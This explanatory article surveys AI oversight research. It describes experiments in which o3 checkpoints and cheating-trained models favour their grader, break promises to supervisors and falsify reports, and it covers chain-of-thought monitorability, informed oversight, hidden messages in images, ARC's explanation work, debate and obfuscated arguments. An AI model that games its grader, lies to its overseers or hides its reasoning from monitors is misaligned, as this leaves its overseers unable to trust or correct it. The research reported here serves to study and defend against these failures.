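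To check the method against known answers, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party for all three. In the comprehension test, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users. On three other sets of tasks, though, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

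Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new loyalty least well. Their explanation is plausible, and the gap did move towards users after training. But the explanation also suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable than its size in any one model.

A second check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had taught to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests that graded them. In the comprehension test, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating method, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

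### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different stages of one RL run. The run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so none of the checkpoints was the public version of o3. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions of each conflict.

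Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, because those gaps should then have grown too. The evidence for the increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

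The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

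| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. The bigger change was in the other copy, which mostly stopped lying once it believed that the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promise 91% of the time, so someone who saw only that copy could easily have taken it for an honest model. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

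In this experiment, the chain of thought often stated the reason. In one example the researchers picked out, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and planned to make the promise and break it. But the measurement doesn't depend on the model stating its reason, because it compares what the two copies do.

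Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence that Anthropic found in its models' activations. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The second result is more informative because a model could be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness.

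### How far the result reaches

The method ranks the influence of two named parties on a certain kind of task, but it can't rule out that something untested, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, matters more than either. Most of the tasks were short, and the main trend comes from a single training run. The document training may also have changed the models in ways beyond instilling the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't check for this broadly on unrelated tasks.

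The first attempt to find the effect in another model failed. On 4 December 2026, a LessWrong user, vigji, published *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the beliefs didn't take hold. They had to adjust their own documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

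More capable models may also make the method harder to use. If a model can detect that a belief was planted, it could hide the behaviour the belief was meant to reveal.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 result raises the question of why RL would make a model care more about its grader. In the simplest case, a model shows some trait with probability p, and earns an average reward r₁ when it does and r₀ when it doesn't. One small step of training then changes the log-odds of the trait by an amount proportional to

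p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

A trait that never appears in training can't spread, and training neither favours nor discourages a trait that doesn't affect the reward. When the grader approves of exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker gets as much reward as a model that shares their aims, so more training can't be relied on to remove reward-seeking.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a much more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers report that the framework worked in tests on different RL pipelines and models.

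One such pressure may come from variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a separate post with a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A rough calculation shows why it might. If a model gets 1,000 practice episodes in one environment, a trick that works only there can get as much reinforcement as the habit of working out what the grader wants. If the episodes are split evenly across 100 environments, each local trick gets at most 10 episodes of practice, while the general habit can benefit from all 1,000.

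In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor. This is one possible explanation for the trend that Højmark and colleagues found, but a toy model can't show how common reward-seeking is in models that people use. If the hypothesis is right, training on more varied tasks, a standard remedy for narrow tricks, could encourage the broader trick of reward-seeking.

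### Visible reasoning in 2026

Experiments with pairs of retrained copies are too slow to check every answer a model gives, so developers still rely heavily on reading chains of thought. OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that in almost every setting, reading the reasoning caught far more than looking only at actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at controlling what their reasoning looked like, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there.

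By December, visible reasoning was becoming a weaker guide. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning and how well they control what they write, and looked at what affects each ability. A model that doesn't need written reasoning can leave its real reasons out of it, and a model that controls its written reasoning can make it misleading. The first ability improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. The second can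 increase with RL and with training on text written by other models. A model with either ability doesn't necessarily hide its reasons, and the researchers call both measures imperfect. Still, the link between text prediction and the first ability is awkward for developers, because better text prediction is one of their main goals.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor, and all three improved. In models without such problems, the extra stage made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe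 responses.

However, a text can predict an answer without explaining it. If the planner printed "I will take the road past the school" before every such tour, the message would predict the route perfectly but wouldn't mention the fee. To find out whether the fee affected the choice, the dispatcher would still have to change the fee.

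## What an overseer must know about an action it did not select

The dispatcher could test for the toll fee because she already suspected it. If the planner has information she has never thought about, she doesn't know what to change, and has to score its proposals using only what she knows. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), called this the problem of *informed oversight*. Developers can train a system by rewarding the actions an overseer rates highly. Christiano argued that this is safe only if the overseer can use everything the system knows about how good each action is. Here "knows" covers any information that shapes what the system does, whether or not the system has anything like a mind.

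### The drawbridge timetable

Suppose the planner can send the van over a drawbridge or around the ring road. The bridge goes up on half of all mornings. The planner has the bridge's timetable and the dispatcher doesn't.

| Route | Dispatcher's estimate | Real time if the bridge stays down | Real time if it goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the bridge | 70 minutes | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Ring road | 75 minutes | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |

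Her estimate of 70 minutes is right on average, so she gives the bridge route the better score. A planner trained on her scores will learn to propose the bridge every morning, even when its own data imply the trip will take 90 minutes. The van then averages 70 minutes, but it would average 62.5 if the planner used the timetable for her benefit. The planner isn't trying to deceive her, but her scores don't reward it for using the timetable.

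Arbital's article *Informed oversight* states the condition more exactly. U(y) is the real value of an action y, and B(y) is the judge's estimate of that value, which the system receives as its reward. Training works as intended if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate relative to the system, which roughly means that the system can't predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. The action with the highest expected reward is then also the action with the highest expected value, as far as the system can tell. The judge can therefore make many mistakes, as long as the system can't predict them.

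A judge who is smarter than the system may still fail this condition, because the system can find facts while choosing an action, and the judge may never consider those facts.

### Actions that are easier to take than to check

Christiano's first example was a system meant to make original art. To judge a painting's originality, the overseer needs to know which other works influenced it. If the system looked up pictures while it worked, she can check which ones. If it memorised them during training, the information is in its parameters and she has no simple way to extract it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues apply the idea to novels in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A fairly simple system could copy a book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. A human judge would spot the copying at once if she compared the two books, but she would need to know which book had been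 copied.

Sometimes even a brilliant judge can't check what a system has done. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that draws cats and could hide encrypted messages in the least important bits of each picture. Those bits ought to be random, and a well-encrypted message also looks random without the recipient's private key. Arbital gives a cleaner version using a *one-way function*, which scrambles text easily but is practically impossible to reverse. The system is told to produce a string that is not the scrambled form of any short text beginning with 111. It could cheat by scrambling such a text, and the result would look random to a judge who didn't have the original.

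In another of Arbital's examples, a system fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and its entries are good only if they belong to some complete solution. The judge may be able to find solutions herself, but they probably won't match those entries. This case is much easier to fix, because the system can prove its entries are good by showing the rest of its solution, and the judge can reward it for doing so. A comment on Arbital's article points out that the hidden message has no such remedy. A short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it's clean, and the system has no reason to give the judge that proof. The shortest tour has the same asymmetry, except that here the system may already have the one counterexample.

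Christiano later used a more practical example, a system that defends a computer network and gets a high reward when the network doesn't appear to have been attacked. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because harmless-looking traffic can do a lot of damage. The system could earn its reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them from her.

### Rejecting whatever the overseer can't follow

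An overseer could give low scores to actions she doesn't understand. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

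Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, asked Christiano in an online discussion why the overseer couldn't reject the action now and wait until she had better AI assistants to explain it. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time her assistants could explain today's actions, the system would be capable of more sophisticated ones that they couldn't explain. Developers who insisted on understanding everything would fall behind those who didn't.

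Dai also suggested that the overseer ask herself how much she would approve of the action if it had been her own idea. She sometimes makes mistakes with her own ideas too, and Dai asked why the system's should be worse. Christiano answered that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works. The exceptions are people who get lucky or find the decision by running a very powerful search, and he thinks powerful searches are dangerous for the same reason.

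His essay on adequate oversight explains what goes wrong when a system searches many possible actions for one with an argument that the judge will accept. In the network example, the system might consider thousands of changes to the settings and try to build a case for each. The judge sees one change and one good argument, but the system may also have found that the argument works only if nobody mentions a certain server. The system has picked an action it knows more about than she does, and its search favours arguments that leave out whatever would have changed her mind. She might have judged quite well any action she thought of herself.

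Requiring a fuller report helps only to a limited extent. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that the system produce an action with a report meant to help the overseer evaluate it. For a story, the report could list the books the story borrows from. But such a list wouldn't reveal a hidden message, and nobody knows what form of report would expose misconduct the designers hadn't thought of.

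The system also needs a reason to write an honest report. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (Saunders) points out that if the system's reward is the overseer's score plus a bonus for informativeness, the two parts conflict whenever good information lowers the score. According to the comment on Arbital's article, a system that picks both the action and the report may also choose actions because they give it a lot to report. For example, a novel with forty borrowed passages, all listed in the report, could score higher than an original one.

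### When an overseer counts as better informed

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define an overseer that wouldn't have these problems. An overseer is *universal* if it is better informed than any computation below a certain size. Christiano hoped to build one from people assisted by AI. In his proposal of *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands them to AI assistants and combines the answers. Developers then train a better assistant to imitate the result. Debate between AI systems is another candidate for building a universal overseer.

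To apply this definition, we have to say what a computation believes. This is easy in the overseer's case, because Christiano assumes that it answers questions honestly, so we can ask it. A chess program only outputs moves, but we can show it a position, assume that it is trying to win, and work out what it would have to believe for its move to make sense. It might believe that Black wins a particular line, or that a pawn is worth three *tempi* (extra turns). Similarly, if a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 had that number not been prime, it is fair to say that the program knows 113,327 is prime.

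Christiano calls this *ascribing* beliefs, and he doesn't claim there is one correct way to do it. Someone could also assume that the chess program is trying to play like a human, and infer its beliefs about people. A universal overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes. A method isn't reasonable if the knowledge comes from the method rather than the program. If a program says "yes" to every question, for example, it would be silly to credit it with knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

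Next he has to define "better informed". Requiring the overseer to be more accurate about every quantity would be hopeless, because even a true piece of information can push some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore asks whom an outside observer would trust. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ the overseer's, and 𝔼² those ascribed to the system. The overseer *dominates* the system, from this observer's point of view, if

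𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the other two believe. In words, whatever the observer learns about the beliefs of the overseer and the system, her best guess about X is whatever she expects the overseer's answer to be.

In the drawbridge example, let X be the time over the bridge. An observer who knows nothing about today's timetable expects 70 minutes, and so does the dispatcher, so the two sides are equal. Now let Φ be the fact that the planner expects 90 minutes. The observer knows that the planner has the timetable, so the left side rises to 90. The right side is the dispatcher's estimate, which is still 70, so the condition fails. If the dispatcher gets the timetable too, both sides are 90. Dominance therefore requires that the system's opinion add nothing to the overseer's.

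This condition is demanding because the observer must also trust the overseer over herself, so the overseer has to know everything she knows. Christiano says that a debate judged by someone called Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does. A commenter noted that even a random number the observer had just thought of would make the equation fail. Christiano considers this dependence on the observer a flaw in his definition. He hoped to base a better one on justified belief, but saw no obvious way to define it that way.

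In other respects, the condition is weaker than it seems. The system may still be right where the overseer is wrong, if the system makes a lucky guess that nobody had reason to trust. No single overseer has to dominate every possible computation. Christiano's overseer becomes more powerful as the system does, and ideally needs to be only slightly more powerful than the system. In the practical version, the overseer may also look at the system's internal activations or its training data.

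### Why the choice of a₁ over a₂ would be good news

With a universal overseer, people could learn something from a choice they don't understand. Suppose the system's reward for an action a is the overseer's estimate of its value, 𝔼¹[U(a)], and suppose the system always takes the action with the higher reward. It takes a₁ when it could have taken a₂. Then

𝔼¹[U(a₁)] > 𝔼¹[U(a₂)].

Let X be the difference U(a₁) − U(a₂), and let Φ include everything the choice reveals about the system's beliefs. By dominance,

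𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ] > 0.

So the observer should expect a₁ to be better, even though she may have no idea why. The first inequality also holds for the uninformed dispatcher, since she prefers the bridge route. The next step fails for her because the planner can have information that would reverse her preference. If she is universal, the planner has no such information.

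The observer gets a justification that rests on the overseer's authority. It doesn't show that the action is optimal, because there may be an action a₃ that neither the system nor the overseer thought of. The argument also assumes that the system is choosing for the sake of reward, so it can't be used to discover why the system selected the action.

That assumption becomes doubtful once training is over. Christiano considered a system that behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number, then turns on its users. During training, it may not be planning to deceive them, so it may have no belief about deceiving them for the overseer to detect. He therefore wanted to combine universal overseers with a deliberate search for situations in which the system would misbehave. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger raised the related difficulty that if a system once searched for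 ways to deceive people, and training then compressed the results into something like a table of responses, nobody would ascribe a plan to the table. The overseer would have to be universal with respect to the whole training process, including the stage when the search took place.

### Alien reasoning

For some systems, Christiano can explain how an overseer might learn what the system knows. Suppose a training process finds a program that predicts well by deducing consequences from a few rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can follow the deductions, see that the rules account for the past data, and conclude that the rules are probably true. If the program instead simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer also has to work out which atoms make up Bob.

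He worries more about methods that work but don't resemble any reasoning people use. In his main example, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a grid of numbers. One can read each number as the probability that two statements are both true, and the grid has to follow the rules for such probabilities. Many grids do, so the program picks the one that maximises a certain quantity from linear algebra and reads its forecast from one corner. If the forecasts are good, the rest of the grid may contain accurate beliefs about other things, perhaps including whether a certain company is about to collapse, and a universal overseer would have to know them.

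Christiano chose this example partly because there is an argument for why such a grid might tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think an overseer can depend on having such an argument. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding the method, and may be much harder. A version that people can follow may also be much longer than the method. And he thinks some good methods may work without any clean argument for why they do.

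The overseer would then have to learn from the method's record, which covers only the corner of the grid that anyone has checked. KataGo also had an excellent record, but that record didn't extend to positions with rings of stones. Christiano hopes a careful reasoner could get further by looking for an interpretation of the grid that explains both why the numbers follow the rules and why the forecasts come true. A simple interpretation that explained both would give the reasoner a reason to believe what it implies about the other entries. He calls this discussion speculative, and says that opaque methods that "just work" worry him much more than systems that design other systems by reasoning.

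### How much of the system the overseer has to understand

Dai suspected that informed oversight amounted to reverse engineering. If overseers had to work out how a trained model does everything it does, they would in effect be writing the program by hand and could never keep pace with developers who just train models.

Christiano answered that a universal overseer may rely on an intuition because it works. The overseer needs to do more only when the same intuition carries information that its record can't confirm. His example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. People could come to trust his intuitions by comparing many of them with proofs, but the intuitions might also suggest things that nobody can prove. It is usually reasonable to extend the trust, since "his intuitions are true" is a simpler hypothesis than "his intuitions are true exactly where I can check". That reasoning fails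 if the source of the intuitions has aims of its own and tells the truth now to exploit people's trust later. Such a source can have a perfect record, so its answers alone don't distinguish it from an honest one.

Dai then asked whether the overseer needs only enough understanding to make sure the model isn't doing something malign, which might be a lot easier. Christiano said the overseer needs to understand what facts the model knows. This requirement doesn't depend on anyone's idea of "malign", and it is narrower than fully understanding what the model is doing. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Fitting the formula is much easier than designing it by hand, but he thinks the result probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't.

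This answer is better than Dai's suggestion, as the drawbridge planner shows. Even a perfect detector of malign intent would find nothing wrong with the planner, and the van would still wait at the bridge. The dispatcher needs to know the timetable, but not how the planner searches for routes.

Dai wasn't satisfied about the unconfirmed cases. He thought the hypothesis that a source is reliable only where people can check might remain almost as likely as the alternative, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Even an independent 1% chance of error at each step gives about a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. Christiano asked where Dai's estimate of near-even odds came from, and said that a source of this kind is probably not catastrophic unless it also actively works to push the whole system off course. If he is right, an ordinary mistake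 would do limited damage, but his reply doesn't give the overseer a way to tell such a source from one that is working against her.

### Doubts about reading beliefs from behaviour

A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* objected to ascribing beliefs at all. He argued that inferring beliefs from behaviour has the same problem as inferring preferences from behaviour, which he had shown to be impossible in general, even when favouring simple explanations. If a chess program gives away its queen, an interpreter could conclude that it wants to win but misjudged the position, or that it judged the position correctly and wants to lose. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about how rational the program is, and that assumption determines which beliefs the interpreter ascribes to it.

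Another commenter asked whether a program that converts pictures from one format to another has a belief about which format is better. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming there was a fact of the matter. He requires the overseer to compete with every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a system. Silly ascriptions don't make this harder, because an observer has no reason to trust an arbitrary belief over the overseer's. A system is hard to dominate only if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

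Ascribing too little knowledge to a system is more dangerous than ascribing too much. An overseer can pass Christiano's test without knowing something the system has worked out, if every method that counts as reasonable misses it. Christiano calls the meaning of "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. For example, it is unclear whether a reasonable method would ascribe to an atom-by-atom simulation of Bob the knowledge that he is unhappy, or only knowledge of where his atoms are.

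### ARC's search for explanations

Christiano presented the 2019 definition as preliminary. ARC's later work kept the aim of finding out what information a model has, but relied less on people being able to follow the answer. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a model that predicts a smiling face will appear on a camera. The prediction may be based on a person standing there or on somebody tampering with the camera. An explanation of the prediction is good enough if it distinguishes these two cases.

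ARC considers it much more demanding to require an explanation that humans can understand than to require any explanation at all. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it would have been happy with an explanation of up to 175 billion parameters, which nobody could read but a computer might find while training the model. An explanation may even need to be larger than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by rules that fit into perhaps 200 bits, yet explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC hoped that finding such explanations would take no more computation than finding and running the model.

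More recently, ARC has concentrated on estimating how a model will behave from its parameters, without extrapolating from examples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, rules out assuming that a model does well on average because it did well on 100 random inputs. Training has shaped the model to look good, so it could behave differently on inputs that people haven't seen. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic before it has done so even once, and then train the model to lower that estimate. For one simple type of neural network, ARC has a method that beats sampling on average over random parameters. It plans to watch the training process as well as the finished model, because a finished program can in theory be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

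Researchers have made less progress on the part closest to informed oversight, which was meant to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as with the tampered camera. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that the plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, including the behaviour of GPT-5.6. People can measure how often that model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The second, riskier bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not.

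In 2019 Christiano doubted that every good method has a clean argument that people can understand. That doubt is compatible with his later view if many explanations are too large for anyone to read. An overseer would then get a reliable estimate of what a model will do, without being able to read the explanation behind it. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

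## Judging by comparison: debate and rival advisers

An overseer who can't work out what a system knows may be able to get help from a second system of similar ability that has a reason to object to the first. She then only has to decide which one makes the better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way, and researchers have since tried it with both people and language models as judges. Chess players have tried something similar with human advisers, some of whom were lying.

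### Alaska or Bali?

In the debate game, two AI systems called Alice and Bob receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. Training rewards each system only for winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, but the judge can't tell from that alone whether somewhere else would be better. Bob then suggests Bali. If the judge can correctly compare any two destinations, the debate needs no further steps. Bob can beat any answer except the best one, so Alice's only safe choice is to name the best. The workshop's owner had to think of her own foil, whereas Bob has a reason to supply the most damaging one.

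The judge's first comparison can be wrong. Bali sounds warmer than Alaska, so she may prefer it until Alice points out that her passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind. The possible points and replies form a huge tree, and the judge follows a single path through it. If both sides chose their best arguments, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one chess game between strong players is evidence about an opening move.

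The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a first test, two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing six pixels to a judge program. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the two sides chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false answer in advance.

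### What a judge with little time can decide

One exchange is enough to dispute the claim that a tour is the shortest. Alice names her tour, Bob names a shorter one or gives up, and the judge adds up the distances. A claim about the best move in a game takes more exchanges, because it has the form

there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that, for every reply, ... Alice wins.

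Alice makes the choices that follow "there is", and Bob makes those that follow "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, such debates cover *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, as well as questions about perfect play in games with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for every question in PSPACE, some judge working in polynomial time will reach the right answer if both sides play optimally.

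For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The lower half has 95 and the upper half 73, so if her two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

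The judge in a debate needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation of s simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob chose and 3 for its two inputs and its output.

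So a judge could follow one line of play and settle the claim that no better move exists. However, these results assume that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. A real Bob may miss a refutation that a perfect Bob would find, so his failure to refute a move doesn't prove that no better one exists. Two copies of KataGo debating a position with a ring of stones could both overlook the danger, and the judge would see a confident, one-sided debate. A certificate of optimality doesn't depend on anyone's skill in this way.

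### A flaw that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also exploit an opponent's limited computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which Barnes and Christiano call the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example again uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify it he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to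 do that. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one step in a million is wrong, checking 100 at random will find it about once in 10,000 attempts.

Claims of optimality are easy to defend this way. Alice can divide all the tours into groups and claim that no group contains a tour shorter than the one she is defending. Bob may have good reason to think a shorter tour exists without being able to produce it.

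Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could recognise an obfuscated argument by how it differs from the reasons that led the debater to the answer. They concluded that this wouldn't work, because an honest expert's argument can differ from their reasons too. An expert may reach a conclusion through intuitions that a layperson can't check, and must then construct a separate argument for the judge. Even an honest debater may therefore win with a justification that isn't the reason they chose their answer.

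### Making Alice find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. The debate continues with the claim she picked, and a human judges the final, small claim directly.

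Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same thing again within that claim, he is off by about one point. So she gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

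One of their examples is a drug that two thirds of studies support. If 8 of 12 studies are favourable, the majority disappears when 2 of those 8 are flawed. If the 2 are picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being flawed and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. By contrast, in a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, one error in a random place gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but always ruins the proof, so ρ is 1,000.

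Going through groups of tours and finding no shorter one is a fragile argument, because a single shorter tour would refute it. If Alice has only fragile arguments, the protocol will reject her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are fragile.

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate had to be repaired because an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Researchers who trained language models with the protocol also saw it fail, and traced the failure to a mismatch between the theory's assumptions and the way training works. Beth Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

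### People and language models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, which had 507 participants. Participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

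The improvement is real but leaves many errors, since guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

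A debater can also win by appealing to a judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side exploited a bias, such as the tendency to favour longer arguments. Judges chose that side 121 times out of 196. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debate chose it only 2 times out of 8, but that is too few decisions to show that looking for inconsistencies protects people.

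Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic is useful. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis.

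### Chess advice from liars

Chess is useful for testing whether people can use advice they can't fully check, because the result of the game shows whether they chose well. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving a player advice from an *oracle*, a program much stronger than the player. The player doesn't know whether the advice is designed to make them win or lose. The chance that it is designed to make them lose is high enough that always following it would be worse than ignoring it.

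A hostile oracle would have to suggest moves that look good and turn out badly several moves later. The best move can look strange, and a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can, so a friendly oracle might have to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can recognise as good. Miller and colleagues also suggested giving the player both kinds of oracle and letting the oracles debate.

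*Deception Chess* describes a small version of this with human advisers. In the first game, three stronger players advised Alex against a chess program, but two of them were secretly trying to make him lose. The organiser's very rough estimates put Alex at 800–900 on the American rating scale, the program at 1200–1300 and the advisers at up to 1600.

Alex won. He said that judging whether a suggested move was better than the alternatives was much easier than finding the best move. But when the organiser asked who the honest adviser was, he gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being honest. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust before betraying Alex, but the program collapsed before he got the chance. At one point the liar invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of a move that the honest adviser supported. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so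 the lie may have saved the game.

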